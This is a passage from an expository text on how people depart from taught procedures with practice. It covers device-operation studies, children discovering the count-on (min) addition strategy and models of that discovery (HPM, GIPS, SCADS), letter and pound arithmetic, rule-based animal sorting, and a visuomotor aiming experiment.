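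On the first test, Kieras and Bovair told people to do exactly what they had learned, and hardly anyone took a shortcut. On the second, they asked for shortcuts. A week later they gave the test again without mentioning shortcuts. People who knew how the panel worked took a shortcut 48% of the time when one was available, compared with 16% for the rote group. The taught method is known, so this is a clear departure from it, but the earlier request for shortcuts may have prompted it, and people had too little practice for the experiment to be much of a test of compilation.

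Knowing how the panel worked also led to mistakes. In the group that had learned about the phasers, 28% of errors were failures to press a firing button, compared with 5% in the rote group. People who made this error had wrongly concluded that the panel could not fire. Both groups also made a mistake that looks like several procedures blending into one. When the phasers were broken, the correct procedure was to try one accumulator and then report a fault. Most people tried the other accumulator too, as they had learned to do for other faults.

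### Whether practised operators still use the description

Peter Bibby and Stephen Payne adapted Kieras and Bovair's panel to study how the effect of instructions changes with practice. Newcomers to their task take about 30 seconds per problem, but only about 7 seconds after 20 problems. In an experiment published in 1993, they gave people different kinds of instruction for the same device and then different kinds of task to do with it. At first, people with one kind of instruction did better on one task, and people with the other kind did better on another. This pattern disappeared with practice.

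Knowledge compilation is a natural explanation. Beginners have to work from the facts in their instructions, and some facts suit one task better than another. A list of operating steps, for example, makes it easy to see what to press next but harder to work out which part has failed. With practice, everyone learns rules for the tasks they do, so the facts they started with matter less and less.

Bibby and Payne found the same cross-over in a study published in 1996, and it again disappeared with practice. This time they also used people's spoken accounts of what they were doing to build simulations of how beginners and more experienced people did the tasks. Compilation could adequately explain the effect of practice for only one of the two instruction groups. The other group changed strategy in a way that compilation could not explain, so Bibby and Payne added a heuristic for modifying procedures,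 based on work by the computer scientist Robert Neches. The heuristic revises the procedure using a remembered description of how the parts of the device are arranged.

Kieras and Bovair's broken booster shows what such a heuristic can add. Compiling the taught procedure would make a person faster at switching on the power, selecting an accumulator, pressing the button and reporting a fault, but it would not reveal that the middle two steps were pointless. To discover that by reasoning, they need to remember that all the power goes through the booster.

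The two accounts differ on what happens to the original description once someone can do the task. In Taatgen and Lee's simulation, all the task knowledge comes from the instructions, but the compiled rules then make retrieving them unnecessary, so the description stays in memory but is little used. In Bibby and Payne's account of their second group, people keep using the description to change the procedure. The 1996 evidence for this is indirect, because it rests on simulations of what people said. Asking people to talk through a task may also encourage them to think more about how the device works than they otherwise would.

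The accounts also have different implications for how operators describe their method. Taatgen writes in *Production Compilation: A versatile cognitive mechanism* that people can consciously inspect facts but not production rules. If compilation has merged or reordered an operator's steps, she may therefore be able to report only the original instructions when asked how she works. An operator who shortened the procedure by thinking about the booster should find it easier to say which steps she dropped and why, at least soon afterwards.

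Both accounts could be right about different operators. Someone who has memorised only a list of key presses has no description of the device, so practice may do little for her beyond compilation. Someone who also knows what the keys control can keep revising the procedure. Kieras and Bovair's results fit this, since the people who knew how the panel worked took three times as many of the available shortcuts as those who didn't. A more direct test would be to tell practised operators that the device has been rewired, leave the panel looking the same, and see whether they change their procedure before it fails.

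## Children taught to count everything who start counting on

Young children learning to add usually count aloud or on their fingers, so an observer can see and hear much of the method they actually use. Adults commonly teach them to count out each number and then count everything together. After some practice, many children instead start from the larger number and count on, although nobody has taught them to.

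To solve 2 + 5 by the taught method, a child says "1, 2" while raising two fingers, then "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" while raising five more, and finally "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" while counting all the raised fingers. That takes 14 counts. A child who counts on from the larger number says "5" and then "6, 7", which takes two. Researchers call the taught method "sum" because its time depends on the sum of the two numbers, and the new one "min" because its time depends on the smaller, or minimum, number. The table also shows two intermediate methods.

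| Method | What a child says for 2 + 5 | Counts for 2 + 5 | Counts for *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (taught) | "1, 2", "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 14 | 2 × (*a* + *b*) |
| Shortcut sum | "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 7 | *a* + *b* |
| Counting on from the first number | "2", "3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 5 | *b* |
| Min | "5", "6, 7" | 2 | the smaller of *a* and *b* |

### Teaching one method and finding another

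In 1977, the psychologists Guy Groen and Lauren Resnick tested whether children would find min by themselves. They taught preschool and kindergarten children to add by counting out both sets. After about 12 weeks of practice sessions, half the children had switched to min without further instruction (Resnick, 1984, *A Developmental Theory of Number Understanding*).

Researchers can detect such a switch from how long children take to answer, even when they count silently. A child using min should answer 2 + 7 faster than 3 + 4, because it takes two counts instead of three, while a child using sum should answer it more slowly, because the total is larger. Resnick lists the 1977 experiment among several in which children's times fitted the min pattern.

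That pattern doesn't show that a child has given up the taught method. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes his earlier study, in which young children's times, averaged over all problems, fitted min well. But when he asked the children how they had solved each problem, they reported using min only 36% of the time. Most reported at least three different methods, and their times on individual problems supported their reports. So half of Groen and Resnick's children had probably begun to count on, but they may still have counted everything some of the time.

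### Watching children discover the method

Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to observe children as they discovered the min method. They chose four- and five-year-olds who could add by the sum method and showed no sign of knowing min. The children's school taught sum, and as far as the researchers could tell, the children received no other instruction in addition during the study. They solved about seven problems in each of about 30 sessions over 11 weeks. After each problem, the researchers told the child whether the answer was right and asked how the child had got it. They gave a gold star for every right answer, whichever method the child had used.

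The researchers also filmed every session and used the films to classify the method each child used on each problem. They therefore knew which method the children had been taught, had seen them use it, and could compare what each child did with what the child said about it.

Seven of the eight children in the final 1989 report began to use min. In *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, Jones and VanLehn (1991) conclude from the films that nobody helped them. Some children found min within the first five sessions, and others only between the 25th and the 30th. All eight also came up with shortcut sum, usually before min.

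Siegler and Jenkins looked for impasses, points where nothing the children knew how to do would get them any further, and found none. According to many theories of learning, people change their method when they reach such a point. The children took longer than usual on the problem where they first used min and on those just before it, but there was no sign in their error rates that these problems were especially hard. Some had already solved the same problem correctly by another method.

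From the eighth week, the researchers added problems such as 2 + 23, which are laborious to count out in full but easy with min. In 1988, while the study was still under way, Siegler thought these problems had helped children discover min. The 1989 report concluded that they had mainly led children who already knew min to use it more. Within two sessions, the use of min rose from 15% to 65% of the problems solved by counting, and it stayed high when the problems became easier again.

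Jones and VanLehn go further and state that no child first used min on one of the hard problems. But the list of first uses they quote from the 1989 report includes the hard problem 1 + 24, along with easy ones such as 2 + 5 and 3 + 1. *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems* (Grupe and Bray, 1997) likewise reports that about one in seven of these first uses occurred on hard problems.

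Grupe and Bray's own study followed 27 kindergartners for 12 weeks and also found that children discovered new methods without first failing with their old ones. First uses of min were equally common on problems with two small numbers, with one number from 6 to 9, and with one number over 10. But the children saw twice as many problems of the first type as of either other type, so a problem with a larger number was about twice as likely to prompt a first use. Children clearly don't need to get stuck to find min, but larger numbers may help. Grupe and Bray didn't teach the children addition, so their study is evidence about discovery but not about drift from a taught method.

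Children who had discovered min (counting on from the larger number) still used older methods, sometimes switching between methods from one problem to the next. Siegler suggests this is sensible because min saves more counting on some problems than on others. Compared with counting from one, it takes one count instead of ten on 9 + 1, but five instead of ten on 5 + 5. Young children are also slower and make more errors on each count when they start from a number other than one. They use min more on 9 + 1 and count from one more on 5 + 5, until they remember the answers.

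### Why min is a different algorithm

Min is so much shorter than sum that it might look like the same procedure with the unnecessary steps removed. Resnick points out that it also includes a step that sum lacks, because the child has to decide which number to start from. Jones and VanLehn identify three differences between the methods:

- The child names one of the numbers instead of counting it out.
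- The size of the numbers determines which one the child names.
- The child counts out the other number and the total at the same time, where sum finishes the first job before starting the second.

Knowledge compilation alone would not produce these changes. Merging the steps of the sum strategy would make a child faster at counting out 2, then 5, then 7. Writing facts into the rules might eventually let her answer "7" to 2 + 5 without counting. Neither would make her compare the two numbers when she first sees 2 + 9 and start counting from 9. Jones and VanLehn (1994) later argued in *Acquisition of Children's Addition Strategies* that the structural differences make this change difficult or impossible to reproduce with standard learning programs, which only reorganise what they already know.

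Shortcut sum is closer to compression, since all its counts already occur in the final count of the taught method. But the child now has to keep track of two counts that don't match. For 2 + 5, she has to say "3, 4, 5, 6, 7" while counting off one to five on her fingers.

Min also gives the right answer only because 2 + 5 equals 5 + 2, which schools don't usually teach in the earliest grades. Children might notice that such pairs have the same answer, but Groen and Resnick never presented the two versions of a problem in succession. A child would have had to remember the first answer to compare them, and a child who could remember it would hardly need to count. Resnick thinks children may assume that order doesn't matter and learn the exceptions later. In support, she notes that children often answer 3 when asked for 2 − 5.

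### HPM: removing wasted steps

Robert Neches, whose ideas Bibby and Payne used to explain how people revise procedures for operating a device, wrote a program called HPM that changes sum into min. The program keeps a record, or trace, of its goals and actions and looks for patterns in them (Neches, 1981). One of its rules is to remove any part of a procedure whose result no other part uses. HPM then builds new production rules that replace or bypass the old ones.

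On 2 + 5, HPM starts by counting out 2 and 5 separately and then counting all 7. After some practice, it detects that the first two counts of the final stage repeat its count of the 2, and that the first five repeat its count of the 5. It reuses the earlier work instead of repeating it, so it constructs two ways of counting on, one from each number. It settles on starting from the larger number because starting from the smaller one still involves some redundant counting.

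To get from sum to min, HPM has to pass through two intermediate methods. Siegler and Jenkins looked for both in their data and found only one, on six problems all solved by the same child, who had already discovered min. That method was probably counting on from the first number, which Jones and VanLehn also report on six problems by one child. HPM does not pass through shortcut sum, which every child used.

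HPM also requires a very detailed memory of its steps on both current and earlier problems. Neches himself asked how this fits with people's limited ability to report such details. The problem is especially serious for four-year-olds, some of whom could not correctly say where they had just started counting.

### GIPS: loosening the conditions for a step

Randolph Jones and Kurt VanLehn wrote GIPS to explain the same change without such a detailed memory. GIPS has 16 operators for addition. Each is an action with conditions that normally have to hold before GIPS carries it out. GIPS learns which conditions are necessary by sometimes trying an action before they all hold and getting feedback on whether it worked.

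To decide whether to try an action, GIPS estimates the odds that it will succeed:

odds = starting odds × sufficiency of each feature present × necessity of each feature absent.

Sufficiency and necessity are numbers that GIPS adjusts with experience. Suppose the starting odds are 1. A feature that usually accompanies success is present and has a sufficiency of 3, and another feature is absent and has a necessity of 0.5. The odds are then 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. GIPS tries the action whenever the odds are above 1, even if some of the action's official conditions don't hold. If the action works, GIPS deletes the conditions that proved unnecessary.

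The most important operators end the count on each hand. On 2 + 5, with 2 assigned to the left hand, GIPS at first ends the left-hand count when its running count reaches 2. Two fingers are always up at that point too, so GIPS adds this as another condition, which doesn't change its behaviour yet.

Later, GIPS tries ending the left-hand count as soon as two fingers are up, before it has updated the running count. The answer is still right, so it drops the condition about the running count. As a side effect, the operator that used to reset the count to zero after each hand no longer fires, so the count carries on through the right hand to 7. GIPS now uses the shortcut sum strategy, which doesn't require counting all the fingers again.

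Next, the child starts counting the larger number first. On the right hand, the count no longer matches the number of raised fingers, and Jones and VanLehn assume that this causes mistakes. They made GIPS sometimes fail when it counted the larger number on that hand, and it learned to start with that number on the left hand, a strategy they call "shortcut min". For 2 + 5, the child still says every number from 1 to 7 but raises five fingers before the other two.

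Finally, GIPS tries ending the left-hand count before raising any fingers. This works too, because it can start from 5, so it drops the condition about fingers and now uses min. When it tries the same thing on the right hand, it gets wrong answers, so it still counts out the 2. If GIPS reaches this stage without having learned to put the larger number first, it counts on from whichever number comes first.

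These intermediate methods match what the children did much better than HPM's do. All eight children used shortcut sum. Siegler and Jenkins did not classify shortcut min separately, but they noted that some children began to put the larger number first while using shortcut sum. GIPS treats counting on from the first number as a possible detour, which is consistent with only one child using that method.

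The comparison favours GIPS, though, because Neches had published his program before Siegler and Jenkins reported their data, while Jones and VanLehn designed theirs to reproduce what the children had done. They also programmed in two of the ingredients, the mistakes on the right hand and a habit of counting whenever a finger goes up. There is some independent support for the mistakes. In *Two Plus Three Is Five*, Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014) report that children using shortcut sum make more errors when the second number is larger. But they point out that a larger number might simply give children more chances to stop too soon or forget the problem.

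GIPS has no understanding of addition, and would learn faulty methods without feedback on when an action had failed. The children got feedback too, but Siegler and Jenkins found that none of them adopted a method that reflected a misunderstanding of what addition is for.

### What later models change

Children may still edit their own procedures, even though HPM made poor predictions. Siegler and Jeff Shrager later built SCADS, a program that also deletes redundant steps but examines a trace of only the most recent problem. Before trying a proposed method, SCADS checks whether the method represents both numbers and includes both in the total, and rejects any method that doesn't. Shrager and Siegler (1998) report that the program discovers the same methods as children, in the same order.

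Hansen and colleagues object that SCADS doesn't explain how children could know enough about addition to reject bad methods before they have mastered it. In their own model, the shortcut sum method arises because a child who has counted to 2 tends to keep counting, and stops when a number seems right. The model produces new methods without a filter to reject bad ones, but they tested it only on sums up to 5.

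A 2026 model gives the taught method a larger role. In *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica first had the model search for the simplest method that gave quick and accurate answers. It began by counting on from the first number and then moved to min, skipping sum and shortcut sum. They then added an initial phase in which the model had to infer the teacher's method. It now started with sum and moved to shortcut sum, which was faster but still fitted the teaching reasonably well. On this account, instruction still influences which methods children try after they stop following it. After shortcut sum, however, the model went through a stage of counting on from the first number, a method that Siegler and Jenkins saw on only six problems.

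### What the children said they were doing

Some children could explain the min strategy the first time they used it, and knew that it was new and more efficient. One called it a "smart answer". Others seemed unaware that they had done anything different. Siegler reports that some said they had counted from one, even though they had audibly started from the larger number.

These last children had begun to drift from the way they had learned to add, but their description of how they added had not changed. They may have been describing what they usually did rather than reciting an instruction, since they still counted from one on many other problems.

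Siegler and Jenkins compared children who seemed aware of their discovery with those who did not. The aware group later used min on about 60% of the problems they solved by counting, while the others used it on less than 10%. Jones and VanLehn take this to suggest that awareness helps a child use a new method again. That is plausible, but with only seven discoverers, it is just as possible that some children understood addition better, which made them more able to explain min and more inclined to use it.

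GIPS can't settle this, because it doesn't distinguish between methods it can explain and methods it can't. Jones and VanLehn propose adding a second program that would try to explain a remembered example of the new method. If it succeeded, the method would become easier to recall and use. The proposal implies that children first carry out a new method and then work out what they did. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, describes the same order in second graders solving problems of the form *a* + *b* − *b*. Almost 90% of them used a shortcut before they reported using it.

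## Letter arithmetic and animal sorting, where remembered cases displace a taught rule

Adults practising letter arithmetic can move from counting to remembering within a few weeks. In this task, A + 2 = C is true because C comes two letters after A, and E + 5 = K is false because the fifth letter after E is J. Hardly anyone knows these facts in advance, so people begin by counting through the alphabet.

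In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) reports an experiment in which people judged whether letter-arithmetic equations were true. Each person practised with ten letters from one half of the alphabet and added 2, 3, 4 or 5 to each. Each sum had a true and a false version, making 80 equations. The false answers were off by one letter. People saw each equation six times per session for 12 sessions, or 72 times in all.

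Beginners typically take about a second, plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each letter they have to count, so adding 2 takes roughly 1.9 seconds and adding 5 about 3.3. By the twelfth session the extra time per letter was close to zero, so adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2. In a thirteenth session, people did sums from the half of the alphabet they had not practised. They slowed down sharply, and each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds.

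This is good evidence that people began by counting and later did something else with the practised sums. It is less clear that anyone taught them to count. Logan and Klapp (1991), in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, describe the task as asking whether C is two letters down the alphabet from A. That description explains what makes an equation true but doesn't give steps for checking it, though counting is the obvious way.

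People's descriptions of their method seem to have changed along with the method. They typically said they counted, but several also said they had deliberately memorised the sums with 5 because these were the hardest. Logan tried the task himself and used psychologists' names, remembering A + 5 = F as A. F. Sanders and G + 5 = L as Gordon Logan.

### A race between counting and memory

In Logan's explanation, called instance theory, a person stores a separate memory, or instance, each time they pay attention to a problem. When they see the same problem again, they start counting while the stored memories start to come back, and they respond with whichever answer comes first. In the simplest version of the theory, practice adds more memories but doesn't speed up the counting or the recall of any single memory.

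More memories mean faster answers because the person needs only the quickest one. Suppose each memory has a 50% chance of coming back within a second. With one memory, the person has to wait longer than a second half the time. With two, they wait that long only if both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, and with four it happens one time in 16. In general, if *S* is the chance that a single memory takes longer than some given time, the chance that all *N* memories do is

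*S*ᴺ,

which gets smaller as *N* grows.

Each added memory also saves less time than the one before. In one simple case, a memory that has not yet been retrieved is always equally likely to be retrieved in the next instant. The average wait for the first of *N* memories to be retrieved is then the average for one memory divided by *N*. If one memory takes 2 seconds on average, the quickest of two takes 1 second, the quickest of four half a second, and the quickest of eight a quarter of a second. This is a power function, like the usual speed-up curve. Logan proves that a broad class of other assumptions about retrieval times also leads to power functions, though often less steep ones.

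Logan points out that rival theories also predicted a smooth curve, so he derives a more distinctive prediction from the same reasoning. Adding memories shrinks the whole spread of waiting times, so a person's times should become less variable at the same rate as they become faster. In letter arithmetic, this prediction held reasonably well for adding 2, 3 or 4 but badly for adding 5, where people suddenly started to improve faster after seeing each equation about 24 times. Logan thinks they then began to use tricks like the psychologists' names.

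Memory can quickly replace a general procedure such as counting. Logan simulated races between such a procedure and memories of earlier answers, varying the speed of each. On average, the procedure finished first in only 21% of races after 16 encounters with a problem, and 16% after 32.

On this theory, practice leaves the original method intact. People can still count if they choose to, and they have to when a sum is new to them. They drift from it only on problems they have practised. Knowledge compilation changes the procedure itself. But it can also build particular answers into rules, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart on practised problems.

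### Choosing one method at a time

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, proposes that people either count to an answer or recall it, rather than doing both in parallel. In his theory, each step of a calculation is itself a retrieval from memory, and a person can complete only one retrieval at a time. When someone sees a problem, the first step of the calculation therefore competes with direct recall of the answer, and whichever wins suppresses the other. Practice strengthens the link from the problem to its answer until direct recall wins every time.

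He tested this by teaching people a method for an invented operation called pound arithmetic. To solve 4 # 17, they learned to subtract the first number from the second (17 − 4 = 13), add 1 (14), and add the result to the second number (17 + 14 = 31). They learned a four-step method for problems that gave the answer and left out the second number. Each person practised 12 problems 90 times over five sessions. For a third of the problems, the computer asked afterwards whether they had used the taught method, recalled the answer or done something else.

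This experiment is unusually informative about drift because it records the taught method, the method people said they were using throughout practice, and response times that help show which method they actually used. At first, people mostly reported using the taught method and took about 13 seconds to answer. By about the sixtieth time through the problems, they reported recalling nearly all the answers, and by the end of practice they answered in about 1.2 seconds. For 41% of the problems, the person reported the taught method up to some point and recall every time after that.

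A final test mixed the practised problems with new ones. People went back to the taught method for most of the new problems, which took them about 8 seconds each at first. They got 28% of the new problems wrong, compared with 2% of the practised ones. If they had practised 4 # 17 and now had to find the missing number in 4 # __ = 31, they did hardly better than on a new problem. Practice had taught them to get from a particular question to its answer, but not to work back from the answer to a missing number. They also used the taught method on about 10% of the practised problems, though they had almost stopped using it by the end of practice. So seeing unfamiliar problems may be enough to bring back an older method.

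Rickard's theory and Logan's predict different learning curves. Logan's predicts that the average time over all trials follows a single power function, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales (once the minimum possible time has been subtracted). Rickard's predicts one power function for trials on which people calculate and another for trials on which they remember. The overall average is a mixture of the two:

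average time = *p* × calculation time + (1 − *p*) × recall time,

where *p* is the proportion of trials on which people calculate. If calculation takes 4 seconds and recall takes 1, the average halfway through the change is 2.5 seconds, even though no trial takes that long. The average therefore bends away from a power function as people switch. Times should also be especially variable at that point, because slow and fast trials are mixed together.

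In the pound problems, the overall average departed systematically from a single power function. When Rickard separated the trials by method, each set followed its own curve well. One participant reported using the taught method almost throughout, and his times followed a single smooth curve. At the start he was among the fastest of the 19 people, but by the end he was the slowest. He still got faster with practice, which counts against the simplest version of instance theory, in which calculation never gets faster.

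Rickard repeated the test with letter arithmetic, asking 21 people to add 3, 5 or 7 to letters. Across all of practice, they reported recalling the answer on about 79% of trials for each number. If memory and counting ran at the same time and the faster one gave the answer, recall should take over sooner for 7, which takes longer to count, than for 3. The equal rates therefore favour Rickard's account. When people reported recall, their response times did not differ reliably with the number added, which suggests that the reports were broadly accurate.

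People's reports of how they solved a problem may still depend on the answers they are offered. Rickard describes an experiment by Compton and Logan that included the option "counted and remembered at the same time". People chose it on 24% of trials, mostly midway through the shift from counting to remembering, and their times on those trials fell between those for counting and remembering. Instance theory predicts this pattern. Rickard's own participants didn't have this option, and few of them chose "other". People may find it hard to tell whether they did two things at once or switched quickly between them, and those who are unsure may choose an option because it is listed. This also matters for the learning curves, because Rickard used people's reports to assign trials to curves.

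### Whether fast answers are really remembered

People might also answer quickly because they have become very fast at counting. Catherine Thevenot, Pierre Barrouillet and colleagues have proposed this for ordinary small sums such as 3 + 2, which most psychologists believe adults answer from memory. If the same were true of letter arithmetic, people would still be following the original steps, only faster, and their method would not have drifted.

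Some evidence for fast counting comes from showing people part of a problem early. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* describes an experiment in which people saw the plus, minus or multiplication sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. Seeing the sign early helped with addition and subtraction but not with multiplication. A person can begin preparing a procedure after seeing only the sign, but needs the numbers to recall an answer from memory. In a similar experiment, people added faster when the second number appeared on the right of the screen, as though they were moving along a row of numbers.

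*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) reports from brain imaging that, as people grow up, activity in part of the parietal cortex depends more on the size of very small sums. If people were replacing counting with memory, one would expect size to matter less. The paper also points out that asking people about their method can't settle the question, because someone who stops reporting laborious counting may be either remembering the answers or counting automatically.

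The dispute is unresolved. In 2018, Chen and Campbell reviewed the main evidence for fast counting and found no reason to give up the memory account. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, replied that they had reached some of their conclusions by excluding problems that a proper test needs to include.

Fast counting is a less convincing explanation for letter arithmetic. People would have to cut the time for each letter from over 400 milliseconds to almost nothing, and some described tricks they had used to memorise answers. Training with isolated, artificial facts is also unlikely to produce automatic counting, according to the 2023 paper. But the return to slow counting in Logan's thirteenth session is weaker evidence against fast counting than it seems, because someone who has practised only with A to J may have become very fast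 at counting through those letters without getting faster from K to T.

Researchers have also looked for signs of counting in how people reject false equations. A person counting from A could reject A + 4 = D on reaching D, before finishing the count. Researchers call this opportunistic stopping. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) question this phenomenon in *Automatization through Practice*, so it may not reliably show when memory has replaced counting.

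The results on Rickard's pound problems are harder to explain as fast calculation. The man who reported that he kept calculating got faster, but everyone who reported switching to memory ended up faster than he did.

### Rules and examples used side by side

Logan and Rickard both describe a change from a general method to remembered cases. Other researchers have described the reverse, in which people first copy worked examples and later develop rules. In *The Role of Examples and Rules*, Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) found evidence of both changes in a single task.

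They had people memorise eight facts about sports, such as that people went skydiving on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. They then explained that each fact illustrated a rule. For skydiving, the second session was always two days later and one hour earlier than the first. People spent four or five days using these rules to work out the day and time of one session from those of the other.

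Participants mostly practised each rule in one direction, such as from the first session to the second. A production rule for getting from the first to the second would not work in reverse, so people who had formed one should be faster in the practised direction. A remembered example would work in both directions, but only for the same days and times. People who relied on memory should therefore be faster on problems they had seen before.

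Both advantages appeared. In the second experiment, people on the last day took an average of 6.40 seconds in the practised direction and 6.72 in the other. They took 6.33 seconds on repeated problems and 6.80 on problems that had not been repeated. The advantage of the practised direction developed only after several days of practice. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people had four methods available, and that their use overlapped:

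- adapting the example they had memorised;
- recalling the rule in words and applying it;
- using a production rule, without recalling the rule in words;
- recalling the answer to the same problem.

Remembered cases could also interfere with the rules. In a third experiment, some people saw the same example on half the trials for each rule. On the remaining trials, they got about 8% of problems wrong in the practised direction and 10% in the other. People who never saw a repeated example got 3% to 4% wrong. In some of the extra errors, people gave part of the answer to the repeated example, perhaps because they had not checked whether it fitted the current problem.

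People's own reports were a poor guide to how they solved the problems. In the first experiment, 15 people said after every problem whether they had used an example or a rule. One always said an example and another always said a rule, which Anderson and colleagues found implausible. On average, people reported using a rule on most problems even on the first day, before they showed any advantage in the practised direction. They may have meant a rule stated in words, or they may not have known which they were using. The researchers dropped the question from the later experiments.

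By the end of the second experiment, people got 97% of the practice problems right but could not recall 37% of the examples they had started from. Unlike the driver who can still recite her instructor's list but no longer follows it, these people had forgotten some of the material they learned from. Because they had started from examples rather than a procedure, their changes of method don't count as drift from a taught method.

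### Animals that look like members of the wrong category

In letter and pound arithmetic, remembering an answer gives the same result as working it out by the method, only faster, so researchers have to infer the change of method from response times and reports. The psychologists S. W. Allen and L. R. Brooks published an experiment in 1991 in which memory and a taught rule could give different answers.

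In an experiment Noelle describes in *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice*, people sorted cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers". They learned a rule that always gave the right answer, such as that builders have at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. They then practised on eight animals, seeing each one five times and finding out after each response which kind it was.

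In the test, participants sorted the old animals and eight new ones without feedback. Each new animal closely resembled a practised one, but with spots added or removed. This put half the new animals in the opposite category from the practised animals they resembled.

| Animal | Legs | Body | Spots | Builder features | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Long | Round | Yes | 2 | Builder |
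| Misleading look-alike | Long | Round | No | 1 | Digger |
| Practised | Long | Angular | Yes | 3 | Builder |
| Harmless look-alike | Long | Angular | No | 2 | Builder |

People sorted about 80% of the harmless look-alikes correctly but only about 55% of the misleading ones, hardly better than guessing. They also took longer on the misleading animals they got right, as one would expect if they noticed a conflict and had to resolve it.

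This difference shows up only on new animals for which applying the rule and relying on memory give different answers. Both methods give the same answer for the practised animals, so someone could sort those perfectly after they had stopped using the rule. The difference appeared after just 40 practice trials, far fewer than in the arithmetic experiments.

Allen and Brooks concluded that people often put a new animal in the same category as a similar one it reminded them of. Noelle asked whether this might be a sensible use of memory. He simulated a memory that retrieves whatever is most likely to be useful, based on how recently and often it has been used and how well it matches the present situation. Although a picture of an animal matches a remembered animal better than it matches a rule in words, the simulation at first always retrieved the rule and made no errors. It behaved like people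 only after Noelle added a mechanism for rehearsal. The simulation therefore shows that such errors can arise in an efficient memory, but it is weak evidence that they arise this way in people.

### Sorting with the rule on the table

If people had to recall the rule, as Noelle's explanation assumes, some of their errors might come from forgetting it. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, prevented this by leaving the rule in view on a sheet of paper throughout. They also suspected that the misleading animals were simply harder to sort by the rule.

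The table above shows why. Someone who checks legs, body and spots in that order can stop after two features for the harmless look-alike, because long legs and an angular body are enough to make it a builder. For the misleading one, they also have to check the spots, because the first two features point to different categories. Some of the harmless look-alikes are especially easy because they have all three features of a builder or none of them. People could therefore make more errors on misleading animals even if they always followed the rule.

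Thibaut and Gelaes changed the order of the features in the rule and compared only animals that required three checks. Among 24 students, the error rates were 10% for misleading look-alikes and 6% for harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they added the easier animals back to the analysis, the rates were 16% and 3%, a statistically significant difference. Part of the effect that Allen and Brooks found may therefore have occurred because the rule was harder to apply to some animals.

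The effect returned in a second experiment, where the new animals looked more like the practised ones. They differed in body shape instead of spots, and a separate group of students, who saw the pictures for only 300 milliseconds, judged them to be the closer match 76% of the time. Twenty other students then did the sorting task with the same controls. They got 45% of the misleading animals wrong, compared with 3% of the harmless ones. They took about 2.3 seconds to sort a misleading animal correctly, compared with 1.6 for a harmless one.

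This is strong evidence that people sometimes set aside a rule they had in front of them. Their answers on the harmless animals show that they could sort new animals correctly. But they may not have looked at the rule each time, especially since the instructions asked them to be quick. The average error rate of 45% also doesn't show how any one person sorted. Anyone who relied entirely on resemblance would have got every misleading animal wrong, so nearly everyone may have switched between methods, or some people may have relied on resemblance while others followed the rule.

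The resemblance can be between individual features rather than whole animals. Thibaut and Gelaes also found the effect when they separated the pictures into parts, such as the head, body and legs, and scattered these around the screen. Allen and Brooks had found no effect when they replaced the pictures with written lists of features. Every drawing of a round body can look slightly different, whereas the words "round body" are always the same. People may therefore have recognised particular drawings of features they had seen before, even when they were checking the features one by one.

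Neither pair of researchers appears to have asked people how they had sorted each animal. Thibaut and Gelaes's students could have read out the rule at any time, but that would have told the researchers which method the students were taught, not necessarily which one they used. Someone who had just sorted a misleading animal by resemblance might say that they had followed the rule, or that the animal reminded them of another one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method people used changed, but they don't show whether people's descriptions of their method changed too.

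Much longer practice may produce something between a rule in words and a memory of individual cases. Kovacs and Ashby (2022), in *On what it means to automatize a rule*, report two experiments on sorting by rule, with about 633,000 trials in total. They conclude that practice linked a whole group of items that were similar in one visual respect, rather than making an abstract verbal rule automatic. A person trained this way could respond correctly to a new item in the group without consulting the rule or remembering that item.

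## An instructed aiming strategy that drifts

Practice usually makes people better at a task, even when it leads them away from the method they were taught. But in the 2006 aiming experiment that Taylor and Ivry later extended, people got worse with practice.

Mazzoni and Krakauer, in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, had 18 people turn the wrist to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight circles, spaced 45° apart in a ring. All eight circles stayed in view. After participants had practised normally for a while, the computer began to rotate the cursor's path by 45° anticlockwise, so aiming at the top circle sent the cursor to the upper left.

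Mazzoni and Krakauer randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group had about 60 movements to get used to the rotation without any advice. The other made two movements, missing by about 45° each time, and was then told that the computer was rotating the cursor's path and that aiming at the next circle clockwise from the target would cancel the rotation. For a target at the top, they would aim at the upper right, and the rotation would bring the cursor back to the top.

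This immediately cut errors to nearly zero. Then the cursor began to land further and further clockwise of the target, towards the circle that people were aiming at.

After a little over 80 movements, Mazzoni and Krakauer told the instructed group to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target, with the rotation still on. If these people had learned only the strategy, they would have missed by 45° again. They missed by only 19° on average, so their hands were turning about 26° further clockwise than they intended. Presumably their hands had also made this unintended turn while they were using the strategy, which would have put the cursor roughly 26° past the target by the end of that phase. When the computer stopped rotating the cursor, they at first missed by 18.5° in the other direction.

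In *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, Albert, Krakauer and colleagues (2022) checked whether people had gradually stopped aiming where they were told. They compared the last three movements before people were told to stop aiming there with the first three after. The direction of movement changed by 47.8°, about what one would expect if people had been aiming at the neighbouring circle, 45° away, until they were told to stop.

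In interviews afterwards, everyone in the instructed group said they were frustrated that they kept getting worse despite the strategy. None of them realised that their movements were bringing the cursor closer and closer to the circle they were aiming at.

### Correcting an error that does not matter

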